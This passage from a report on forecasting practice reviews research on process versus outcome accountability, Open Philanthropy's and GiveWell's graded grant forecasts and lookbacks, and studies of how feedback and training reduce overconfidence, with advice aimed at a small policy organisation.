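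Taylor-Watt gave himself 6.8 overall, the same mark Claude gave him. He wrote his marks alongside the assistants' answers, so the match is weak evidence that Claude was accurate. His marks for the sixteen separate predictions average only 6.1.

Newer models would probably do better than these, but with any model, a team can protect itself against invented evidence by giving the model the settlement rule, asking for a source for every mark, and having a person open that source. Using two models and checking only the marks where they disagree is faster and would have caught the Synapse purchase, but it would miss an error both models made.

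### Answering for reasons or for results

A manager who reads the journal has to decide whether to hold people responsible for how they reached a judgement, which psychologists call process accountability, or for how it turned out, which they call outcome accountability. Process accountability seems fairer when luck plays a large part, but it can become a ritual in which people follow the approved steps and then use them as an excuse.

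Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into failing investments, more attentive to the available information, and better calibrated. In an experiment described by the Rotterdam School of Management, 83 students played managers of a clothing retailer that had tried longer opening hours. Those who had to account for their reasoning made better decisions than those who had to account for results.

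The benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability improved judgements in simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect in either kind of task.

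Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparisons were fair. Participants who had to justify their reasoning usually did not know what the experimenter would consider good reasoning, so they thought broadly to be safe. Employees often know exactly what their managers want to hear and can tell them that. The experimenters may also have shown the participants who justified their reasoning more respect by promising to interview them about how they had reached their decisions, while some participants in the other group were only offered money for good results.

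The last season of the IARPA forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015, provided a longer and more realistic test. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both equally. All the forecasters had the same training and could answer up to 137 questions about world events. The reasoning score depended partly on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.

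This time accountability for results did better. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier scores were 0.14 for forecasters held accountable for accuracy, 0.15 for those held accountable for both accuracy and reasoning, and 0.165 for those held accountable only for reasoning. The gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups widened as the season went on, perhaps because forecasters judged on results felt freer to drop methods that were not working. But forecasters who had to justify their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for explanations by forecasters judged on accuracy. These changes were usually improvements, and about equally so whichever group the writer belonged to.

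The tournament's forecasters had well over a hundred questions and saw results several times a month. Fernhill settles only a handful of important predictions a year, so its staff would learn far more slowly from results, and judging them on each one would mostly reward or punish luck. They also need to learn from one another's explanations. The mixed arrangement suits them best. They keep everyone's Brier scores, and at each review someone who has not yet seen the results rates the written reasons.

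## How Open Philanthropy and GiveWell graded their own grant forecasts

Fernhill will probably settle only a few dozen predictions by the end of the decade. Two large funders have each settled many more and published the results. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants in areas ranging from the welfare of farmed hens to AI safety. GiveWell looks for programmes that do the most good per dollar, mainly health programmes in poor countries. Busy staff at both wrote forecasts as a small part of their jobs, so their experience is a better guide for Fernhill than a forecasting tournament.

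### How Open Philanthropy collected its forecasts

Open Philanthropy began recording forecasts to check the predictions already implicit in its decisions, and it published some of the early forecasts. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), a page about a grant to an AI safety centre, gives a 50% chance that the centre would, among other things, be spending at least $2 million a year two years later.

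Prieto describes forecasting as a routine part of grantmaking by 2022. An investigator who recommends a grant writes up the case for it and her reservations. The document includes an optional section for predictions, with a suggestion to look through the write-up for expectations or worries that she could turn into predictions. She enters each prediction in a table with a probability and a deadline, preferably a date rather than "in one year". She leaves two more columns empty until she can mark the prediction true, false or "not assessed" and add comments.

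Write-ups typically contained three to eight predictions. One investigator was 70% sure that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another was 75% sure that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A third gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, a decision that depended partly on her own recommendation.

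Once the funder approves a grant, staff copy the predictions into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the old predictions while finding out how the grant went. Otherwise she scores them after they come due. Scoring at renewal saves work and lets her review the old forecasts just before she makes a similar decision, but it leaves many predictions unscored for months or years.

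The database gives each investigator and each team a dashboard with a calibration graph. A blue line through each point shows the range in which the person's true success rate for that group of predictions probably lies. The line gets shorter as she settles more predictions. If it crosses the diagonal, she has no strong evidence that she is miscalibrated in that group.

### The results in 2022

According to an Open Philanthropy footnote, staff had made 2,850 predictions by 16 March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. A prediction on the boundary between two groups belongs to the lower one, so a prediction made at exactly 80% is in the 70–80% row.

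| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that staff would have scored by always saying 50%. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, splits it into the three parts explained earlier:

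0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty).

A miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the probabilities staff gave and how often their predictions came true. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. Resolution had far more room for improvement, since it was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A resolution of 0.037 gives useful but limited information about a grant, equivalent to sorting predictions into two equal piles, one of which came true 69% of the time and the other 31%.

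For comparison, untrained forecasters in the first year of Tetlock's tournament project scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting website Metaculus averaged 0.150. The comparison is loose because those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers as news came in, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff forecast each question once.

### How much eight predictions can show

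The bottom row of the table shows that staff were more than 90% sure of eight predictions, but only five came true. Prieto concluded that the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy should give lower probabilities to outcomes that feel almost certain.

If each of the eight forecasts had a 95% chance of coming true and they were independent, three or more would have failed only about 0.6% of the time. Even at 90%, the lowest rate that could fit this group, it would have happened about 4% of the time. One such result is less surprising on a graph with ten groups, because the chance that at least one would look this unusual is roughly 6% on the first assumption and 32% on the second. But earlier research gives reason to expect overconfidence near certainty, so there was already a reason to look at this group.

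The calculation also assumes that the three failures were independent. A write-up usually contains several predictions, so all three could have come from one grant that started late. In that case the group would contain six separate events with one failure, and someone whose 95% estimates were right would see at least one failure in six events 26% of the time. The published counts do not show which grants the predictions came from.

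Prieto's method for drawing the blue lines gives a 90% range of about 34% to 83% for the true success rate. An investigator at Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason to hesitate before forecasting 95%, but couldn't know whether to forecast 80% or 60% instead.

The 94 predictions in the 70–80% group may be stronger evidence, although their gap is smaller. Predictions clustered around round numbers, and around 25% and 75%, so most in this group were probably made at 75% or 80%. If all of them had been accurate 80% forecasts, the chance of 65 or fewer coming true would have been only about 1%. If all had been accurate 75% forecasts, the chance would have been 12%. The original probabilities are needed to tell which is closer.

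In a comment on the forum version of *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, the reader Charles Dillon objected that the funder had been too quick to call itself well calibrated outside the top group. Unlikely things had happened somewhat too often and likely things somewhat too rarely. Each gap might be due to chance, but together they suggested overconfidence. Prieto agreed and ran further checks. The evidence was still weak when he merged all the predictions into two groups, above and below 50%. He also fitted a straight line through the ten points on the graph and found that its slope was probably between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 would be perfect. But this fit gave the group of eight predictions the same weight as the group of 151. Another reader suggested fitting the line to all 743 predictions separately to avoid this problem.

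The investigators were most likely mildly overconfident across the whole scale. This would be overprecision, since their probabilities were too extreme in both directions. Almost all the predictions were about outcomes they hoped for, so if they had mainly been overestimating, even the outcomes they rated unlikely should have happened less often than predicted. Instead, outcomes rated at 10–20% happened 24% of the time.

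### Why calibration was good and resolution poor

Muehlhauser, who led the funder's forecasting work, suggested that the difference arose because people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know and by practising, while good resolution requires gathering information about the particular question and weighing it carefully. Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts took seconds or minutes. An investigator who has seen many new organisations miss their hiring targets can sensibly write 60% in ten seconds, but she would need to ask about the candidates to learn whether her forecast for this organisation should be 30% or 90%.

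The table is consistent with this, since just over half of the scored predictions had probabilities above 40% and no higher than 70%. A well-calibrated forecaster who stays near the middle of the scale can't have high resolution, because events she calls 65% likely don't happen much more often than those she calls 45% likely.

The middling forecasts may have another cause. A reader of the forum post suggested that investigators might choose to make predictions about whatever they felt least sure of, since a prediction with an obvious answer hardly seems worth recording. If so, the poor resolution came more from the choice of questions than from haste. Prieto agreed that this was possible. Open Philanthropy could test the two explanations by having a second person spend an hour researching a random sample of the same questions. If the slower forecasts had much better resolution, haste would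 be the problem.

Prieto doubted that the extra time would be worth it, because investigators have many other duties and calibration alone is already useful. But the funder made roughly one prediction for every $1 million it granted. With that much money involved, an hour spent improving a forecast's resolution is justified if it might change the grant decision, and wasted if nobody would act on the forecast.

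### Why longer forecasts did not look harder

About half of the predictions were made two years or less in advance, and 13% four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and how far in advance a prediction was made, though one would expect longer-range predictions to be less accurate.

He suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hopelessly uncertain. They may also have chosen long-range questions about well-defined processes, where the difficulty of prediction depends more on the number of steps than on the number of years. For example, predicting whether a research team will publish a finding is about as hard for a four-year study as for a two-year one.

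Other forecasting records fit this explanation. In Tetlock's project, where the organisers chose the questions, longer-range forecasts were less accurate. On PredictionBook, a website where users write their own questions, longer-range forecasts scored better. Results were in between on Metaculus, where members write most of the questions but publish them for everyone to answer.

The system's age probably matters too. It was only six years old, so a five-year forecast could have come due by March 2022 only if someone made it in the first year or so. The result is not a reason for Fernhill to trust its staff's forecasts for 2032.

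### GiveWell's review of 198 forecasts

GiveWell also began making forecasts about its grants in 2016, but for years it only checked them one at a time. In 2023 it put them all into a database. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and that 198 of them had been resolved.

GiveWell called its score reasonable without giving a figure. Its calibration graph resembles Open Philanthropy's. Events that researchers considered unlikely happened slightly more often than they had forecast, and events they considered likely happened slightly less often. In the 10–20% group, the average forecast was 17%, but the events happened 25% of the time. GiveWell described this as being too pessimistic about unlikely events and too optimistic about likely ones, but overprecision would produce both errors.

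The review also found that GiveWell and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about how long work would take. GiveWell could not resolve some of its own forecasts because they were about analyses it had not finished by the deadline. Sometimes a programme had run late, and sometimes researchers had not thought carefully about when they would have enough data to update their estimates.

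In January 2022, for example, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million, which Open Philanthropy funded, to install and maintain chlorine dispensers beside village water points in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. The grant page, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, has three forecasts.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell will estimate that the whole programme is at least "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as giving people cash | April 2023 | 60% | Could not settle, because GiveWell had not updated its estimate |
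| GiveWell will have found further countries where the programme could use more than $30 million a year at that level of cost-effectiveness | December 2022 | 70% | False |
| The same, but for more than $60 million a year | December 2023 | 70% | False |

Besides being late, the first forecast had a range as its threshold, so an estimate of 7x could make it count as either true or false. The other two forecasts depended on GiveWell's own search for new countries, and a single cause could have made both fail. All three were about what GiveWell would conclude or find. A forecast of how many people would drink chlorinated water would have tested the programme more directly.

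After the review, GiveWell planned to offer training on how to write and make predictions and to repeat the analysis every year. It also set up a light-hearted staff tournament with questions about elections, the Olympics and celebrity couples.

GiveWell also put some of its questions on Metaculus and offered prizes for useful comments. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* describes how three GiveWell researchers judged the comments without seeing who had written them. The most useful ones brought new evidence or challenged GiveWell's assumptions. One commenter pointed out that boiling water and the time of year might affect chlorine measurements, which GiveWell had hardly considered. Another argued that a trial of reading glasses could be biased because participants knew whether they had received them. Comments like these may be more useful to a small organisation than the outsiders'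 probabilities, because it can use them immediately.

### From forecast scores to reviews of whole grants

Neither funder seems to have published a second set of calibration results. On 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting projects, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. It says its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about grant outcomes.

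GiveWell has also published a different kind of review, called a lookback. Researchers return to a grant after two or three years, gather new data, recalculate its cost-effectiveness and compare it with the original estimate. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two programmes in Nigeria. A $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays small sums to parents who have their children vaccinated, prevented an estimated 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 GiveWell had expected. The programme cost about $20 per enrolled child instead of the expected $40. For the vitamin A supplement programme, GiveWell cut its estimate of deaths prevented from 2,200 to 450 because fewer children lacked the vitamin than it had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway.

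These are large errors in opposite directions. The later figures are also estimates, because nobody can count prevented deaths. Within two weeks of publishing the New Incentives lookback, GiveWell found a mistake in it. The first version estimated that all $120 million of GiveWell's funding for the programme would prevent about 27,000 deaths. The corrected estimate was about 45,000.

GiveWell funds programmes that it estimates to be at least ten times as good as its benchmark. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a recorded discussion, GiveWell's programme director Alex Cohen said it is easy to reject a programme estimated at eight times as if that number were exact. He drew this lesson from New Incentives, which was close to the threshold when GiveWell first considered it and turned out about twice as good as expected.

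Other lookbacks found smaller differences. A grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo did about as well as GiveWell had expected, or slightly better. So did one that helped the Tanzanian government supply health centres with amoxicillin, an antibiotic used to treat pneumonia. The share of centres with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. To judge how much of this rise would have happened without the grant, GiveWell looked at other medicines that the grant had not covered, and found that their supply had also risen, but more slowly. This comparison gives only a partial answer, because the government could have given amoxicillin priority anyway.

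In a lookback, researchers examine how large an error was and what caused it, which a calibration graph cannot show. But comparing their original best estimate with a new one does not show whether they were too sure of the original, because they would also need to have written down a range at the time. GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly because the grants were large and the findings could inform upcoming decisions, so the results may not be typical of its grants.

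GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said that as far as he knew, it was extremely rare for a funder to compare expected and actual results systematically and apply the lessons to later grants. Muehlhauser's impression in 2016 was similarly that few organisations that rely on subjective judgement put much effort into making it more accurate, although experts knew of methods that helped. The published evidence on graded grant forecasts therefore comes mainly from two funders that have worked closely together, and other organisations may do worse.

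### The forecasts that nobody scored

At Open Philanthropy, staff had not marked 602 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due by March 2022 as true or false. They had not yet tried to score 487 of these, mostly because the grants were still active and might be renewed. They had marked the other 115 "not assessed" because the predictions were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition that was never met or a grant that was never made. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so staff could eventually mark them true but never false.

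The missing scores could change the overall result. If those 602 predictions would have averaged 0.29, the Brier score for all 1,345 would be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Someone who says 70% about things that happen half the time would score 0.29, which is not absurdly bad.

Nobody knows whether the missing predictions were that poor. Grants that are still active may be going better than those that have ended, so the missing predictions may include more successes, and scoring them might make the staff look less overconfident. Prieto did not claim to know the direction of the bias and called his analysis exploratory. GiveWell's 198 settled forecasts are also only 30% of its total. Many of the rest were not yet due, but late projects are likely to be among the last to settle, so early results could understate how optimistic researchers were about timelines.

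Open Philanthropy's investigators usually scored their own predictions, which Prieto acknowledged could bias the results. He gave three reasons for not having outsiders score the predictions: much of the information is confidential, a prediction may make sense only to someone who knows the grant well, and a stranger who keeps asking a grantee for details can damage the relationship.

These are good reasons not to have outsiders score everything, but a colleague from another team could still rescore a sample of fifty predictions from the investigators' notes, without contacting any grantees. If the two sets of scores agreed, readers could trust the other scores more. GiveWell avoids part of the problem by publishing its reasons and many of its forecasts, so outsiders can check some of them.

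### Forecasts written to persuade

An investigator usually wants the funder to approve the grant she recommends, and her forecasts appear in the document that argues for it. In the forum discussion, Benjamin Stewart suggested that this might explain the poor result for forecasts above 90%. Someone who wants to sell an idea may write 95% when she believes 80%.

Prieto replied that he did not know how much forecasts influenced decisions, but he thought decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among several. That does not really answer the objection, because an investigator may exaggerate even if her manager gives forecasts little weight.

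Widespread exaggeration by investigators looks unlikely, though lenient scoring could hide some of it. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so if investigators had often exaggerated, outcomes should have fallen short of the stated probabilities at every level. But outcomes rated at 50–60% happened 64% of the time, and those in the lowest probability groups also happened more often than predicted. Only eight predictions were above 90%, so few investigators can have been claiming near-certainty to get a grant approved.

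Even without exaggerating, an investigator can make a grant look good by leaving out the prediction most likely to reflect badly on it. The form asked about worries as well as expectations, yet almost every prediction described a good outcome. This is only a hint of omission, since a worry can be expressed as a low chance of a good outcome, such as a 30% chance that a struggling grantee finds a new director. A calibration graph can't reveal omissions because it covers only the predictions that were made.

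Another reader proposed that someone other than the investigator read the write-up and choose the questions. This would stop investigators from avoiding awkward questions, and the questions chosen would matter to a decision-maker. Prieto said Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but it would be hard to expand because the second person needs a lot of background and investigators have little time to provide it. Fernhill can adopt the idea much more easily because it has only eight staff, who all know the plan.

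### Whether the scores changed any grants

No one has shown that either funder made a different grant because of its forecast scores. Prieto reported in slides that not everyone at Open Philanthropy found writing predictions worthwhile, partly because the predictions had little connection to decisions. Prieto also noted that forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. That is weak evidence against the practice, since the questions may have become harder, but it does not support the hope that scoring would steadily improve the grants.

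Accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to good grants. The Brier score gives every prediction the same weight, so an investigator can score well by correctly predicting nine routine hires while misjudging the one thing that determines whether the grant is worthwhile. Prieto wondered whether staff should spend less time on predictions about individual grants and more on broad strategic questions.

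A funding decision did change for the dispenser programme. Staff from Evidence Action, the charity that runs it, visited households and tested their water, and their figures were close to what GiveWell had expected. But a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded, found much less chlorine use. Evidence Action then ran a follow-up survey and estimated that about 40% fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers than it had believed.

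GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the grant lowered the estimate of its cost-effectiveness from 7 to 5 times the benchmark. GiveWell had no direct evidence yet of a similar problem in Malawi or Uganda, so it made a rough guess that 25% fewer people there were using the dispensers and commissioned independent surveys to check. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026, reports that the surveys found about 2 million people using the dispensers, not 5 million. Even the lowered estimate had been far too high, and GiveWell decided not to renew its support in Malawi and Uganda.

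Part of the discrepancy came from how staff tested the water. They compared its colour with a colour wheel, a reading that depends on the light and the person looking. Evidence Action's staff may have interpreted the results favourably, as an investigator might when scoring her own forecasts.

GiveWell still thinks it was right to approve the grant in 2022, given what it knew. But it accepts that it should have paid for independent checks earlier, and all the grants in its recent safe-water portfolio include outside surveys. Positive lookbacks have influenced decisions too. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that a review of a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour, found the grant far more cost-effective than expected, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million over two years.

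In these cases GiveWell acted on new evidence about the programmes, which a calibration score would not have provided. Forecasts may still have helped in ways that scores cannot measure. Open Philanthropy made forecasts partly to help investigators and managers communicate more clearly, and to judge grantees against what it had expected at the start. Both benefits are plausible, but neither funder has measured them. A funder could do so by asking managers for a provisional decision on each grant before they see the forecasts, then counting how often they change it after seeing them.

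The dispenser case suggests a change to Fernhill's plan. Fernhill's main early evidence that Congress wants its bill is a count of second meetings, kept by people who attend them and want the bill to succeed. An outsider could call the same offices and ask whether they expect to use the text. Before the calls, the staff should write down how many offices they think will say yes.

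## Whether records and feedback reduce overconfidence

Open Philanthropy's investigators were still mildly overconfident after six years of writing down forecasts, but nobody knows how overconfident they would have been otherwise. To find out whether a decision journal helps, researchers would need to randomly assign some decision-makers to keep one, then compare their later predictions with those of people who didn't. A search for such a trial found none. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of parts of the practice, such as looking up old results or seeing one's own scores.

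### Looking up old results instead of remembering them

People who regularly hear how well they have done should become realistic about it. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) tests this with about 230 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter the firm ranks its managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review. It sends them the full ranking and pays each a bonus based on it, typically about 22% of that quarter's base salary. The researchers asked the managers to predict their place in the next ranking and to recall their place in one sent out about two months earlier.

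Of the managers, 48% predicted a higher place than their past results supported, and 21% predicted a lower one. The average prediction was too high by about a tenth of the whole ranking, and managers with long experience were about as overconfident as the rest. The very best performers remembered their old results accurately, but the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers who overestimated their old results were especially likely to predict too high a place.

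Huffman and colleagues think that people misremember bad results because they want to believe they are good at their jobs. Their evidence is a correlation, so people who think highly of themselves may simply exaggerate both the past and the future. Either way, the managers were still overconfident after years of clear results, even though they had a record of them in the table the firm had sent to every manager. Keeping a journal that nobody rereads would probably not reduce overconfidence either.

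Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, tested what happens when people look at their records. To first measure how much memory differs from the record, they asked 144 investors to list up to ten trades from the first half of 2020 that had affected their portfolios most, first from memory and then from their financial statements. The trades listed from memory had an average remembered return of 29.6%, while those listed from the statements had an average return of 21.6%. The difference arose partly because investors remembered individual trades as better than they were, and partly because they forgot 40% of their losing trades but only 30% of their winning ones.

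For their experiment, Walters and Fernbach recruited 366 investors, mostly through online investment forums. They told half of them to look up the two stocks that had made or lost them the most money in 2018, and to write down the returns. They told the others to look up the two sectors in which they had held the most stock, so they also consulted their records but did not write down their returns. Everyone then predicted how far they would beat the market over the next 12 months. They also said how many trades a month they would want to make, at a cost of $1 per trade, if the researchers gave them $500 to invest, and two of them later received the money.

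| | Wrote down past returns | Wrote down sectors | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead over the market | 5.8 points | 9.2 points | 0.30 |
| Planned trades per month | 13.2 | 16.4 | 0.24 |

These effects are small. If the answers in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations means that about 58% of the time, a randomly chosen investor who had looked up her returns would be more modest than one who hadn't, compared with 50% by chance. The investors answered right after looking at their statements, so the effect may not last. Even those who had just seen their returns expected to beat the market by almost six points, which investors as a group cannot do.

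The experiment also measured overplacement, not calibration, because nobody gave a probability or a range. Walters and Fernbach doubt that flattering memories explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. Looking up old results may therefore temper Fernhill's belief that its projects usually work, but it may not make its "80% sure" any more accurate. It is still worth doing because it takes only a few minutes. The director could copy the results of the last ten predictions of the same kind into each new entry before she writes down any probabilities.

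### What finance chiefs learned from missing

The most extensive evidence on overprecision comes from a quarterly survey in which finance chiefs forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also give an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the return falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

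Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added later surveys and followed individual chiefs through 14,800 forecasts. The chiefs expected an average return of 5.0%, which matched the market's actual average, so they were not too optimistic. But they were far too sure about any single year. Their ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while a range that held 80% of the yearly returns since 1950 would have been 40.6 points wide.

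Many of their misses had the same cause. For example, all 280 chiefs who answered in early 2008 missed the crash that followed. But the crash cannot explain the whole pattern, because the ranges were even less accurate from late 2011 onwards, when they contained the return only 24% of the time.

In 4,643 cases, the researchers could compare a chief's range with the one the same chief gave after the year had passed. The average chief widened the range by 2.0 points after a miss, from a starting width of 12.3, and narrowed it by 5.6 points after a success. About half of those who missed gave a wider range the next time, and their new ranges contained the return 29% of the time, compared with 19% for those who had not widened theirs. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' estimate that the chiefs would have needed to widen their ranges by a further 23.1 points to be well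 calibrated.

The chiefs also learned less as they went on. Those who missed on their first response widened their ranges by about 3 points, but by the ninth response a miss had no visible effect. The chiefs with the narrowest ranges most needed to learn, but they learned least. Those whose first few ranges averaged less than 10 points wide barely changed them after a miss, while those who started with ranges of more than 20 points added 7.4 points.

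Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn sensibly but start out too certain. A chief who is sure that the market rarely moves much will treat a large move as a fluke. In a simplified version of the model, she has a belief about the variance of returns (the average squared distance from the expected return) and treats that belief as if it rested on n years of data. After a new result she updates it to

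new variance = (n × old variance + miss²) / (n + 1),

where the miss is the distance between her forecast and the result. Take a chief with a range 14.6 points wide, which corresponds to a variance of about 30, and a market that ends up 17 points from her forecast. If she gives her belief the weight of 10 years of data, the new variance is about 54 and her range widens to 19.4 points. If she gives it the weight of 100 years, the variance rises only to 33 and the range to 15.2. She has seen the same miss in both cases.

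People with firm views about strategy may react to surprises in much the same way. One precaution is to agree on the size of the correction before any results come in. Fernhill could decide now that if fewer than five of its next ten 80% ranges contain the answer, it will make later ranges twice as wide. It should also avoid narrowing its ranges after a success, especially when the answer only just fell inside the range, as it did for second meetings.

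The finance chiefs could all see what the market had done, but they may not have remembered or looked up their earlier ranges, which a journal would have recorded. A chief who has forgotten her range cannot tell that the market fell outside it. Graded feedback could work better.

### Right answers, personal scores and knowledge of the subject

Feedback can tell people the right answer, how well calibrated they have been, or something about the subject itself. Each has different effects.

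In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 69 trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam twelve written cases, including hard ones such as a trembling hand caused by multiple sclerosis. After each case, the trainees gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. Half of them then saw the correct diagnosis next to their own.

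Both groups got a little over 40% of the cases right, and both were somewhat overconfident. Seeing the answers did not bring confidence closer to accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.46 for trainees who saw the answers and 0.42 for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the cases they diagnosed correctly, trainees who had been seeing the answers were more underconfident, by 0.35 compared with 0.25. Their mistakes on some cases seem to have made them doubt themselves on all of them. With only 69 trainees and a crude measure of confidence, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But a decision-maker could also respond to a painful review by becoming less confident about every prediction. Fernhill's 60% predictions came true 60% of the time, so its staff would gain nothing by lowering them along with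 the 90% ones.

Explanations may teach more than just being told whether an answer was right. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also read how to recognise the correct diagnosis. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, and 116 interns finished.

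| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the next 10 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Right or wrong, with an explanation | 68% | 64% |

The interns without feedback were about 8 points too confident, while those with feedback were barely overconfident. Feedback raised the interns' confidence, but it closed the gap by raising their accuracy even more. Staal and colleagues also measured how closely the interns' confidence tracked their accuracy. They found an improvement overall but none on difficult X-rays, though the test included only two of those, so that result is weak evidence. The interns learned to read X-rays within an hour or so because the same five diagnoses kept coming up. Fernhill will not get such rapid repetition when it predicts what will happen to bills.

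*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) more cleanly separates the effects of learning about the subject from those of learning about one's own calibration. In the experiment, 84 students saw 100 slides of paintings and sculptures and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, which mostly warned against extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All three then judged another 100 slides. The table gives their overconfidence in percentage points (average confidence minus the share of correct answers) and the share they got right.

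| | Before | After | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | | |
| Calibration graph | 18.8 | 10.6 | 56% | 58% |
| Art lecture | 17.6 | 18.4 | 57% | 71% |
| Neither | 18.8 | 16.8 | 58% | 60% |
| **Easy slides** | | | | |
| Calibration graph | 4.2 | −2.2 | 73% | 75% |
| Art lecture | 4.1 | 11.2 | 74% | 81% |
| Neither | 4.9 | 2.3 | 75% | 79% |

The graph reduced overconfidence but did not improve the students' resolution, because it taught them nothing about art. The lecture greatly improved their resolution on the hard slides, but it left them at least as confident as their knowledge justified, and their overconfidence on easy slides almost tripled. On the hard slides, the lecture still improved the Brier score more (from 0.287 to 0.233) than the graph did (from 0.293 to 0.259).

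Fernhill therefore needs both kinds of feedback. A month of talking to congressional staff should help the team tell promising offices from those that are only being polite, but it may also make the team more confident than its new knowledge justifies. The team could check for this in its calibration table.

Other experiments on personal scores had similar results. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on their calibration improved it. Stone and Opel report that the forecasts were about football games and that feedback on resolution improved nothing. They also describe a 1980 study in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions and discussed each person's scores with them after every session. Calibration improved,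 and most of the improvement came right after the first session. This is encouraging for anyone with little time, although the first session alone involved 200 graded answers.

### An hour of training and three years of practice

The IARPA forecasting tournament tested training with harder questions and over a much longer period. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three seasons of about nine months each. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without a training course.

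The course took about an hour, and forecasters completed it online before their first forecast. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them against overconfidence and excessive caution. In a short test, they rated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

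Moore and colleagues took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability the forecaster gave it with how often such outcomes happened.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

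Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by making them slightly less confident, and the benefit lasted the whole season. This is the strongest evidence that an inexpensive measure can reduce overconfidence about real events, because it comes from a large randomised experiment rather than a single laboratory session. The absolute reduction was only about two points, since even the untrained forecasters were not very overconfident.

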